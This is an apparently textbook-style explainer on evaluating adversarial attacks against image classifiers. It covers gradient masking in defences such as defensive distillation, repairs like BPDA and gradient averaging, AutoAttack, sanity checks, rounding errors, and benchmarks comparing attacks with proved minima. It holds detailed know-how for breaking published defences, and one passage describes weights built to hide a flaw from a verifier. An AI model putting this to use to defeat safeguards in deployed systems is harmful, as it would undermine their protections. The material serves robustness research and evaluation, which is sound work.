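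The defenders of testing with full access have the better argument when the question is whether a model is robust. An engineer who tests her own model already has the weights, and ignoring them would only weaken her search. But the argument is about what she knows, not which method she runs. PGD used the weights of the Mądry network and still found far fewer adversarial examples under L2 distance than a random search that used only the scores. A worst-case test should therefore include searches that ignore the gradients, since a searcher with full access can run those too. Success rates with full access don't measure how likely an attack is in practice or how expensive it would be.

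## Checking what a search returns

Testing the Mądry network under L2 distance with PGD alone would make it seem far more robust than it is. A reported success can also be wrong, because an adversarial example may stop working once someone saves it as an image file or runs it through the deployed model.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of a failed search passing for a robust model is defensive distillation, a training method that Papernot and co-workers proposed in 2015. It divides the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

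```
p_i = exp(z_i/T) / ( exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_k/T) )

1  train a network with T = 100
2  record its probabilities for every training input
3  train a second network of the same design to reproduce them, also with T = 100
4  use the second network with T = 1
```

During training, the second network learns logits about 100 times as large as usual to make up for the division, and they stay that large in use, when they are no longer divided. Carlini and Wagner found that the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. In the original tests of distillation, the success rate of existing searches fell from 95% to 0.5%.

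With logits that large, the probabilities of the wrong classes usually round to zero, and so do the gradients. This stopped the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues. That search lowers −log(p_t), the loss of the target class, whose gradient should in theory be large when p_t is tiny. The program presumably rounded p_t to 0 before taking the logarithm, which left no gradient to follow. L-BFGS worked again when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before computing the probabilities, or used the gap between logits as the objective.

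The version of JSMA that uses softmax outputs failed for the same reason. Papernot and co-workers had used it against their distilled networks, although they had designed JSMA to use logits.

The logit version has no rounding problem, but Carlini and Wagner report that it fails on distilled networks too. They attribute this to a flaw that Combey and colleagues also described later: JSMA gives a class with almost no chance of being predicted the same weight as the leading one. They argue that larger logits magnify this flaw, but size alone can't explain the failure. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every score by 10,000 but leaves the signs and the ranking unchanged, so JSMA would choose the same pixels. Training on another network's probabilities must also have altered how the logits change relative to one another.

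Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that a small change to JSMA was enough to defeat defensive distillation. They ran it on the softmax of the divided logits, changing one pixel at a time. It reached the target class for 96.4% of the digits and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network the same search succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, but they had tuned the search for distilled networks.

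The Carlini-Wagner methods needed no repair, because they work on the gap between logits and adjust c to its size. They succeeded on every image, with these average distances for a randomly chosen target:

| | Digits, ordinary | Digits, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

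Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the L2 and L-infinity distances by about 80%, but a change of 0.023 is still only six of 255 brightness levels.

They also trained digit networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. In earlier tests, the success rate of existing searches had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. But the average distance to the adversarial examples that the L2 method found had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). So a higher temperature had made the older searches fail more often without moving the adversarial examples any farther away.

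Adversarial examples built on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one if the ordinary network misclassified them by a wide margin. Nearly all of them transferred once the confidence parameter κ, which sets the minimum margin, reached 40, while κ = 20 was enough between two ordinary networks.

### Three ways to lose the gradient, and how to get it back

Distillation is one case of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted the masking that results from a defence's own design by its cause:

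| Gradients | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or numerical instability | Use a differentiable stand-in for that step when computing the gradient |
| Random | The defence changes the input or the network at random on each run | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Vanishing or exploding | A long chain of computations, such as a loop that "cleans" the image | Use a stand-in, or search over a new variable that bypasses the loop |

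The stand-in method is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Suppose that a defence g processes the input before the network f sees it, and changes it only slightly. The search runs the real defence to get the output, but treats g as if it did nothing when it computes the gradient:

```
output:     f(g(x))
gradient:   ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)
```

Put a step in front of the two-input network that rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1. The true gradient is now zero almost everywhere, and PGD never moves. With BPDA, steps of 0.05 and a budget of 0.2, a run that starts at (0.67, 0.58) goes like this:

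| Point | After rounding | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| (0.67, 0.58) | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.1 |
| (0.70, 0.53) | (0.7, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.70, 0.48) | (0.7, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.70, 0.43) | (0.7, 0.4) | −0.1 |

The second step doesn't change the output, because x2 still rounds to 0.5. After the third step, x2 rounds to 0.4 and the class changes. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary search, because its gradients are only approximate. The output must still be computed with the real defence. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for the output too was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

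For a defence that is random, one gradient reflects one draw of the randomness, and the next draw may undo the step. Averaging fixes this:

```
g = ( ∇L(f(t_1(x)), y) + … + ∇L(f(t_k(x)), y) ) / k
```

Each t_i is a fresh draw of the random change. Ten draws per step gave a useful gradient against a defence that switches off neurons at random.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018, whose designers claimed robustness against white-box search without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The repaired searches broke six completely and one partly. These are some of the accuracies under attack:

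| Defence | In the original test | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, trained on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more probable images | 46% | 9% |

In the second row, the encoding lowered accuracy. The training method of Mądry and colleagues without the encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same budget. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoded network had trained against a weak search, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

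The designers of random resizing had dismissed a search over many random patterns as computationally impossible. They had tested only a small fixed set of patterns, and their search overfitted to it. Averaging over fresh patterns gave examples that the network misclassified in all ten runs.

Defense-GAN was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues only partly broke. It replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator. They found adversarial examples among the generator's images, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The real version changed them enough to make the attack fail. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the images.

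### AutoAttack

Repairs like these take thought for every new defence. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch the common failures without any tuning. It combines four searches:

| Part | Amount of search | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | One run of 100 steps | Networks that behave randomly |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 100 steps for each of nine target classes | Very large logits |
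| FAB, targeted | 100 steps for each of nine target classes | Very large logits, and it minimises the distance |
| Square Attack (random search) | 5,000 queries | Useless gradients |

An input counts as robust only if all four searches fail on it. This is stricter than reporting the highest of the four success rates, because two searches that each succeed on half of the inputs may together succeed on all of them.

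The targeted loss differs slightly from the DLR loss for untargeted search:

```
targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2 )
```

With the original denominator, z_(1) − z_(3), the loss would be exactly −1 whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third, so its gradient would be zero and the search could not progress. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this, but the loss then requires at least four classes.

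Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They recommend the ensemble as a minimum test for a new defence. It is only a minimum because it isn't adapted to the defence. If a network rounds its inputs, for example, the three gradient-based parts have no useful gradient, and the result depends entirely on 5,000 random queries.

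### Two recent defences

The same mistakes still occur. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network guesses a class, at random half of the time, and receives a reward if the guess is right. They compared such a network with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10, and also combined this training with training on adversarial examples:

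| Accuracy under | Ordinary | Trial and error | Trial and error, plus adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps, L2 budget of 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% | 36.3% |
| AutoAttack, last column of results | 11.6% | 12.0% | 32.4% |
| PGD examples built on the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 30.9% |

AutoAttack evidently ran with a smaller budget, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Under PGD the trial-and-error network looks by far the best, but under Auto-PGD it beats the ordinary network by about one point. Adversarial examples generated on the ordinary network fool the trial-and-error network almost every time. PGD also ranks the last two networks in the wrong order.

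Zou and colleagues traced the failure to the gradients. On the ordinary network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8). On the trial-and-error network, they tended to point slightly against each other (about −0.2), so the steps partly cancelled out.

The PGD row alone is a sign that the search may not be working. An L2 distance of 7 on a small colour photograph is a change of about 32 brightness levels per value, and Carlini and Wagner needed an average distance of only 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong class on their own CIFAR-10 network. A working search should have reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, but this one left it at 5%.

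Zou and colleagues read the last AutoAttack column as the result of Square Attack alone. It looks more like the cumulative result of all four parts, because the FAB figures are identical to those for the search before it on every network. This reading doesn't change their conclusion that the trial-and-error network is hardly more robust than the ordinary one, but it means the column isn't separate evidence from a gradient-free search.

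Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, studied a detector that finds faulty products by comparing each patch of an image with patches from a few photographs of flawless products. The anomaly score is the distance to the most similar patch. The score's gradient is too noisy for PGD because the most similar patch keeps changing, so they trained a small network to predict the distance and ran PGD on that network.

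The detector's AUROC is the probability that it gives a faulty product a higher score than a flawless one, and guessing gives 50%. With four reference photographs, PGD cut the detector's AUROC on the MVTec-AD dataset from 97.5% to 25.8%, so it usually scored flawless products higher than faulty ones. A defence that shifts the image at random and cleans up its features raised the AUROC to 76.2%.

Khan and Krawczyk then adapted the search to the defence by averaging over ten random shifts and using BPDA:

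| AUROC with the defence | PGD | Adapted search |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 59.4% | 55.4% |

They conclude that the adapted test rules out masked gradients. The test does show that much of the gain on MVTec-AD survives a better search. On VisA, though, the adapted search did slightly less damage than plain PGD despite having more information, which suggests that a stronger search exists. They left out AutoAttack because the detector has no logits, but AutoAttack's random search needs only a score and could have run on the real detector without the small network in between.

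### Checks to run before believing a failure

Carlini and colleagues collected tests that would have exposed many of these errors. The most useful ones are listed here from cheapest to most expensive, with the outcome for PGD on the two-input network when it starts from (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.2:

| Check | Outcome for a sound search | Outcome on the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on distance | Accuracy falls to zero | As expected: the run reaches (0, 0), class B |
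| Double the number of steps | Hardly any change | As expected: the run stays at (0.3, 0.3) |
| Add ten or more random starts | Hardly any change | Problem: a quarter of the starts succeed |
| Search without gradients | Finds nothing that PGD missed | Problem: one random point in 56 is misclassified |
| Run a solver | Finds nothing that PGD missed | Problem: it returns (0.7, 0.3) |

If accuracy stays above zero with no limit on distance, the search is broken, because it could have replaced each image with one of another class. An L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can then do better than guessing. This check catches vanishing gradients. For example, when both logits of the small network are multiplied by 200, PGD never leaves (0.5, 0.5), however large the budget. The check does not catch a search that works but moves towards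 the wrong boundary, as the table shows.

If doubling the number of steps finds more adversarial examples, the first run stopped too early, and it is worth doubling again until the number found stops rising. Carlini and colleagues report that 100 to 1,000 steps are generally enough on photographs with a budget of 8/255, but that attacking one defence took a million. If a single large step finds more adversarial examples than many small ones, the step size is probably badly chosen or the search is stuck at a local peak.

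If random starts improve the result a lot, the result depends on where a run begins. More starts will then help, but trying a different loss or several target classes may help more.

Gradient-free searches use less information than gradient-based ones, so they should do worse on each input as well as on average. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per input, a search that uses only scores or labels, and examples transferred from a similar undefended model. If any of these succeeds where PGD failed, the gradients are probably masked, and those inputs are where to look for the cause. If they all fail, that is weaker evidence that the gradients are not masked, because random defences also hinder most gradient-free searches. For such a defence, the searcher can first fix the randomness to one value. If the search still fails, something other than the randomness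 is stopping it.

A complete verifier can prove whether an adversarial example exists, while the other checks only give evidence, but it can rarely handle the full model. An engineer can instead train a much smaller network with the same defence and run both PGD and the verifier on it. Suppose that PGD finds adversarial examples for 60 of 100 images and the verifier finds them for 75. PGD then misses a fifth of the vulnerable images on the small network and may well miss more on the large one. Matching numbers would be encouraging, but the large network may still mask its gradients in a way that the small one does not. The comparison also requires a defence that the verifier can encode. For other defences, an engineer can use the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which takes less computation. It plants adversarial examples in the model and checks whether the search finds them.

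Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence could pass every check on such a list and still be useless. Each new defence needs a search designed against it.

### Rounding and the valid range

Even when a search succeeds, its result needs checking. Rounding pixel values to the 256 levels of an image file can make the model classify an example from a minimum-distance search correctly again, because the search stops just past the decision boundary. Rounding rarely has this effect on examples from the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.1, which is about 25 levels per pixel.

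Suppose a search on the small network returns (0.6755, 0.3245), where the margin is −0.004 and the class is B. Rounding to the nearest levels on the scale from 0 to 255 gives 172 and 83, which changes the margin to +0.004 and the class back to A. Raising the first feature by one level, to 173, gives a margin of −0.024 and restores class B. Carlini and Wagner used this repair.

The searcher can also allow for rounding in advance. Rounding moves a feature by at most 1/510, and beyond the bend the margin changes by up to 7 + 1 = 8 times that, or 0.016. An example with a margin below −0.016 therefore remains adversarial after rounding, as long as it stays on that piece of the network. For an image with thousands of pixels, the same calculation gives a very cautious limit, because most of the rounding errors cancel out. It is simpler to save the image in an uncompressed format, reload it and run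 the model.

An example outside the valid range causes a similar problem. The small network assigns the original (0.1, 0.6) to class A with a margin of 0.3. DeepFool without limits on the features returns (−0.053, 0.447), which is in class B but invalid because no feature can be negative. Clipping the first feature to 0 puts the point back in A with a margin of 0.047, so it is no longer adversarial. The nearest valid point on the boundary is (0, 0.4), which is slightly farther from the original than DeepFool's point. The search has to keep the features within the valid range at every step and test the point after clipping.

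Programs often rescale pixels before passing them to the network, so it is easy to apply the budget in the wrong units. If the program divides each pixel by 0.25, a change of 8/255 to the rescaled value is a change of only 2/255 to the image, and the search uses a quarter of the reported budget. Khan and Krawczyk avoid this by rescaling the step size and the budget along with the pixels.

### When the solver and the deployed model disagree

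Solvers usually reason about exact numbers, while a deployed network rounds after every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, even the order of a sum matters:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000  =  0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1  =  1
```

Near 100 million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. Because of such rounding, two programs that add the same products in a different order can return slightly different logits. Solvers also accept small violations of their constraints. Suppose a mixed-integer solver limits a ReLU's output h with the constraint h ≤ u·a, where u is an upper bound on the output and a is 0 when the ReLU is off. If the solver accepts 0.00001 as 0 and u is a loose bound of 10,000, a ReLU that is "off" can have an output of 0.1. The solver may therefore return a counterexample that the real network classifies correctly.

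The organisers of the 2026 verification competition had to decide which counterexamples to accept. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so a judging mistake would have greatly affected a program's score. Earlier competitions had allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem being solved, because one program could correctly prove that a region has no counterexample, another could return one from just outside the region, and the judges would have to count both answers as right.

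The new rule treats the input and the output differently. The submitted input must satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of one program, ONNX Runtime, and check the result:

| Input | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the constraints exactly | Satisfies them exactly | Correct |
| Satisfies the constraints exactly | Misses by at most 0.0001 | Correct with tolerance |
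| Violates the constraints | Any | Incorrect |

An answer in the middle row earns full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a program that reported a proof.

The small network shows why the middle row is needed. With ε = 0.17499, just under the true minimum of 0.175, the lowest margin is 0.00008, so a proof of robustness is correct. An input tolerance of 0.0001 would admit (0.67509, 0.32491), which the network misclassifies, and that answer would contradict the proof. The new rule counts that input as incorrect. The input (0.67499, 0.32501) lies inside the region and misses the boundary by 0.00008, which is within the range of rounding differences, so neither the program that returned it nor the one that proved robustness is penalised.

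Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds. For an input extremely close to the boundary, the verdict may depend on the software and hardware. Keeping both the same makes the verdict repeatable, but another program could still give a different verdict.

Rounding can also make a proof false, and by far more than 0.0001. Suppose that someone changes how the small network computes logit A:

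```
u       = ReLU(x1 + 100,000,000)
logit A = ReLU( (u − 100,000,000) + x2 )
```

In exact arithmetic, this is still x1 + x2, and a solver correctly proves that there is no adversarial example within 0.15 of (0.5, 0.5), with a lowest margin of 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, x1 is lost to rounding when the network adds the large number, so logit A is just x2. The network still classifies the original input correctly, by 0.5 to 0.4. But at (0.35, 0.35), which the proof covers, logit A is 0.35 and logit B is 0.4, so the deployed network returns B.

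Training is unlikely to produce such weights, but someone who wanted to hide a flaw from a verifier could insert them. In ordinary networks, the rounding errors are usually tiny, and requiring the solver to prove a margin of at least 0.001 instead of 0 gives some protection. A guarantee for the deployed network would also need a bound on the rounding error of every operation, in the order and at the precision the deployed program uses.

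## How close the methods come to the true minimum, and at what cost

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but a search that settles on the wrong boundary can be off by much more. From (0.5, 0.5) on the two-input network, DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner method and their successors all return an L2 distance of 0.424, when the true minimum is 0.198. Researchers have measured these errors on trained networks in two ways. They can compare search methods with one another on networks of any size, but this shows only which method finds the smallest distance. To measure how far a search is from the true minimum, they compare its result with a solver's exact answer, which is possible only on networks that the solver can handle.

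### Search against search

Carlini and Wagner ran their three methods and the older ones on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. They counted any change that reached the target class as a success, however large it was. These are the average distances for a randomly chosen target, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%:

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: Carlini-Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
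| L0: JSMA, softmax outputs | 45 | 110 | not run |
| L0: JSMA, logits | 56 | 58 | not run |
| L-infinity: Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity: basic iterative method | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L-infinity: fast gradient sign method | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

The fast gradient sign method missed the target for 58% of the digits, even when it could use any ε. It moves in one direction, taken from the gradient at the original image, and that direction often never enters the target class. The basic iterative method reached every target on the two smaller datasets, at distances only slightly above those of the Carlini-Wagner method. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, its distance was smaller (0.0078 against 0.0092), although Carlini and Wagner write that their methods always found the closer examples.

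The gap is much wider for L0 distance, where JSMA changed about three times as many pixels on digits. The softmax version of JSMA did worse than the logit version on CIFAR-10, the reverse of what Wiyatno and Xu found. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network heavily overfitted its training data, so it may have been too confident for softmax derivatives to be much use.

JSMA has no ImageNet results because it would have to score about 36 billion pairs of features in each round for an image of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour channels. Carlini and Wagner recorded it as always failing because they could not run it. The softmax version doesn't need to search over pairs, so a better program could have run it.

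DeepFool can't target a chosen class, so its results should be compared with the Carlini-Wagner results for the easiest target. DeepFool's L2 distance was 2.11 against Carlini-Wagner's 1.36 on digits, 0.85 against 0.17 on CIFAR-10, and 0.91 against 0.32 on ImageNet. Part of the difference comes from comparing one DeepFool run with the best of many targeted runs.

### Search against the proved minimum

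In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used the solver Reluplex to measure how much closer to the original images the Carlini-Wagner method's adversarial examples could have been. They needed a tiny network, with three layers and fewer than 100 hidden units, which was 97% accurate on handwritten digits. They tested 90 cases, ten images with nine targets each, on both an ordinary network and one trained on PGD examples, using L-infinity and L1 distance. In each case, Reluplex started from the Carlini-Wagner example and searched for a closer one, halving the interval containing the minimum distance until it was narrower than 0.001.

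| Network and distance | Cases finished | Average gap, finished cases | Average gap found so far, all 90 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 | 34.9% | 3.3% |
| Trained on PGD examples, L-infinity | 81 | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Trained on PGD examples, L1 | 64 | 6.3% | 4.5% |

Under L-infinity distance, the Carlini-Wagner search was about 12% from the true minimum in the cases where Reluplex finished. On the ordinary network, those 38 cases are not a random sample. Their Carlini-Wagner distances averaged 0.042, compared with about 0.078 for the other 52, probably because a wider region gives the solver more to rule out. For the unfinished cases, the last column counts only the improvement Reluplex had made before time ran out, about 2%. The true average gap over all 90 cases is therefore at least 6%, and could be above or below 12%. The second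 network provides better evidence because 81 of its 90 cases finished. The 34.9% figure is weak evidence because it is based on only six cases.

Some misses were much larger than the average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the distance that the search had found. As on the two-input network, this happens because descent moves away from the nearest example and settles in another local minimum. When Carlini, Katz and colleagues first took a small step from the original image towards the proved nearest example, descent converged to it. Random steps helped little, because with 784 pixels hardly any random direction leads towards one particular example. On the two-input network, about a third of the random starts lie beyond the bend.

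When the search misses the minimum by a wide margin for one target, it also tends to do so for other targets of the same image. For an image of a 9 on the PGD-trained network, the proved minimum was between 21% and 47% smaller than the search result, depending on the target. Trying all nine targets therefore protects less against a large miss than nine independent attempts would.

The proved distances also show whether training on PGD examples moves adversarial examples farther away or only makes them harder for the search to find. On the 35 L-infinity cases that finished for both networks, training increased the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven of those cases, the nearest adversarial example was closer after training, by 12.8% on average.

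The factor of 4.2 depends on which cases finished. Over all 90, the closest known examples average 0.061 for the ordinary network and 0.203 for the defended one, a ratio of 3.3. That ratio would rise if closer examples exist for the ordinary network's unfinished cases. For the same 35 finished cases, the Carlini-Wagner distances alone give a ratio of 4.3, so an engineer without a solver would have judged this defence correctly.

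### Images that PGD misses

A fixed-budget search makes a different kind of error: it finds nothing although an adversarial example exists. Tjeng and colleagues counted these errors on all 10,000 test images of digits. The four networks in this table have the same design, with 4,804 ReLUs, but each was trained to make proofs easier at its own ε:

| ε | Wrong without any change | Wrong or vulnerable, by PGD | Wrong or vulnerable, by exact search | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
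|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the others. It excludes images that the network already misclassifies, because finding those takes no search. The difference between 4.11% and 4.38% is small, but it means that PGD missed one in nine of the correctly classified images that have an adversarial example.

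PGD succeeds if it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, meaning the set of points from which gradient steps lead to that example. If the nearest example is well inside the budget, there are usually many others around it, and their basins take up much of the allowed region. If it is only just inside, the basins tend to be small. The effect is mild in the two-input network, whose nearest example is at 0.175. A random start succeeds 22% of the time at ε = 0.18 and 30% at ε = 0.25. On the digit networks, PGD's success rate dropped steeply as an image's minimum distance approached ε.

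This doesn't fully explain why the misses grow with ε, because each row of the table is a different network. At the same minimum distance, PGD did worse on the networks trained for larger budgets, so the training must also have made the search harder. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside ε, so that it looks robust to PGD but isn't. Their analysis used one random start per image, and more starts would have found some of the missing examples.

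Fast verifiers can be farther from the true minimum than attacks are. On small networks not trained for verification, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best lower bound from faster, incomplete verifiers was less than half the true L-infinity minimum. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* reports wide gaps between proved bounds and PGD distances that even its tightest linear programs did not close. Given Tjeng and colleagues' result, most of such a gap is probably due to the bound rather than to PGD.

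### Do these results carry over to large models?

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested has 107,496 ReLUs and classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. At ε = 8/255, PGD missed between 18% and 23% of the vulnerable images, similar to its miss rate on the digit networks. The figure is a range because the solver left a few images undecided. But this network misclassifies 73% of unaltered photographs, which makes it unlike most networks people deploy. Solvers work best on networks trained to suit them, and that training may also change how well PGD works.

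Search distances seem to track the true ones. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compared them with exact distances from Tjeng and colleagues' program, on digits and CIFAR-10, and found a strong linear correlation for every architecture and training technique. Adding more attacks improved predictions of the exact distances, with diminishing returns. A linear fit can therefore correct a typical overestimate, and search distances are more reliable for comparing two models than for estimating either model's true distance. The UG100 dataset contains the adversarial examples from both the solver and the searches, so anyone can score a new attack against the exact answer.

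Amir and colleagues made a similar comparison for finding the largest disagreement between two networks. On 120 pairs of networks that control internet traffic, a single sign step matched the solver's answer for 70 pairs, and PGD matched it for 104. The task became harder when the outputs also had to satisfy constraints. On networks that drive a simulated car out of a valley, a version of PGD with penalties matched the solver for 38 pairs, gave a worse answer for 35 and failed to meet the constraints for 47. These searches started from the middle of the region, without random restarts, so a more careful search might have done better.

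Amir and colleagues used the disagreement scores to discard unreliable networks. Under one of their three selection rules, they discarded a bad traffic controller when using the solver's scores but kept it when using PGD's, so small errors in a search can change which networks are kept.

The 2026 verification competition is a more recent comparison on a wider range of networks. Even excluding the sentence classifiers and the problems designed to defeat PGD, the baseline that relied on PGD found over a quarter fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN. The organisers choose challenging problems, so PGD probably does worse there than it would in everyday use.

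For a large undefended image classifier, how close a search comes to the true minimum hardly matters at the usual budgets, because a decent search succeeds on almost every image. For a large network trained to resist attacks, nobody knows exactly how close the methods come. The best available evidence is how much later searches improve on earlier ones. For example, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the Mądry team's CIFAR-10 network from 47% to 44%. Such an improvement is only a lower bound on what the first search missed. It would be surprising if PGD missed nothing on these large networks, but results on small networks don't show whether to expect 5% or 40%.

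### AttackBench

When the true minimum is unknown, each method can be compared with the smallest perturbation that any method found. Cinà and colleagues did this in AttackBench for 102 implementations of about twenty attacks on image classifiers. They allowed each implementation at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward and backward passes.

Their measure, called optimality, starts from the curve of a model's accuracy as the budget ε grows. A stronger attack pushes the curve down sooner and leaves a smaller area under it. For each image, they also take the smallest distance that any of the attacks found. Together these distances give the curve of an ideal attack, and the score is:

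```
optimality = ( a·ε0 − area for this attack ) / ( a·ε0 − area for the ideal attack )
```

Here a is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε0 is the budget at which the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero, and both areas are measured only up to ε0. An attack that finds no adversarial examples within ε0 scores 0, and one that matches the ideal attack on every image scores 1.

For example, if two correctly classified images have best known distances of 0.1 and 0.3, then ε0 is 0.3 and the ideal area is 0.2. An attack that finds distances of 0.15 and 0.3 has an area of 0.225 and scores (0.3 − 0.225)/(0.3 − 0.2), or 75%. An attack that finds 0.1 and 0.6 scores 100%, because the area beyond ε0 isn't counted. Overestimating the distances of the most robust images therefore lowers the score little or not at all. The measure also can't detect an error that all the attacks share, such as the one the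 descent methods make on the two-input network.

The best scores on CIFAR-10 were 98.4% for L0 distance (σ-zero), 92.9% for L2 (DDN, tied with Auto-PGD) and 97.6% for L-infinity (targeted Auto-PGD). The leading methods were often within a few points of one another, while different programs for the same method could be more than 50 points apart:

| Auto-PGD on | Better program | Worse program | Difference noticed in the code |
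|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, L2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% | DLR loss instead of cross-entropy |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | AdvLib, 97% | Original code, 39.1% | DLR loss instead of cross-entropy |
| CIFAR-10, L1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 26% | One random start instead of five |

The loss may not fully explain the first two rows, since the same two programs scored about equally on CIFAR-10. In the third row, the five starts used up the 2,000 passes before the program could try smaller budgets. Using five starts isn't a mistake, since they are more thorough than one if there is time for them.

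Cinà and colleagues also found bugs, including a version of DeepFool that crashed on certain labels. Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner method computed the gradients of two logits separately instead of the gradient of their difference, which doubles the number of backward passes. Anyone who reports that a method failed should therefore name the implementation and its settings.

The pass limit disadvantages the Carlini-Wagner method, which normally takes thousands of steps for each value of c. Cinà and colleagues limited its whole search to 2,000 passes, and its L-infinity version scored only 62.5% on CIFAR-10. That score doesn't measure the best result the method could reach with more computation.

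### Taking the methods apart

Complete attacks differ in several ways at once, so a ranking doesn't reveal which part of the winner made it win. Sheatsley and colleagues split eight known attacks into six choices:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner loss, DLR, or simply the correct class's logit |
| Saliency map | JSMA's, DeepFool's, or none |
| Distance that shapes each step | L0, L2 or L-infinity |
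| Random start | Yes or no |
| tanh change of variables | Yes or no |
| Optimiser | Plain gradient descent, Adam, Auto-PGD's momentum, or FAB's step back towards the original |

Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks. PGD, for example, combines cross-entropy loss, L-infinity steps, a random start and plain gradient descent, with no saliency map or change of variables. Sheatsley and colleagues ran every combination on seven datasets, from phishing websites and network traffic to CIFAR-10, with both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. As in AttackBench, they scored each attack by how closely its curve followed the best result that any attack achieved at each budget.

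They also let computing time count towards the budget:

```
budget used = distance + θ · computing time
```

With θ = 0 only distance matters, and the experiment raised θ to 2 in steps of 0.1. Weighing distance against time is sensible, but adding the two makes the result depend on the units and the speed of the computer, so a particular θ has no meaning outside that experiment.

No combination was best at every budget. Rankings for one distance were a poor guide to rankings for another, and the ranking on CIFAR-10 did not resemble the ranking on any other dataset. Taking time into account changed the order of the L0 attacks considerably but hardly affected the L-infinity attacks. Adversarial training also changed the rankings greatly. For L2 distance on digits, the ten best attacks on the ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. An engineer who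 chooses an attack by testing it on an undefended model may therefore end up with one of the worst for the defended model.

All 86 statistically significant comparisons involving the tanh change of variables favoured the alternative. Adam performed best in half of the 503 comparisons between optimisers, more than any other, but few of the top attacks in AttackBench use it. Both results can be right, because Adam may improve many mediocre combinations of parts without improving the best attacks, which already rescale their gradients and shrink their steps.

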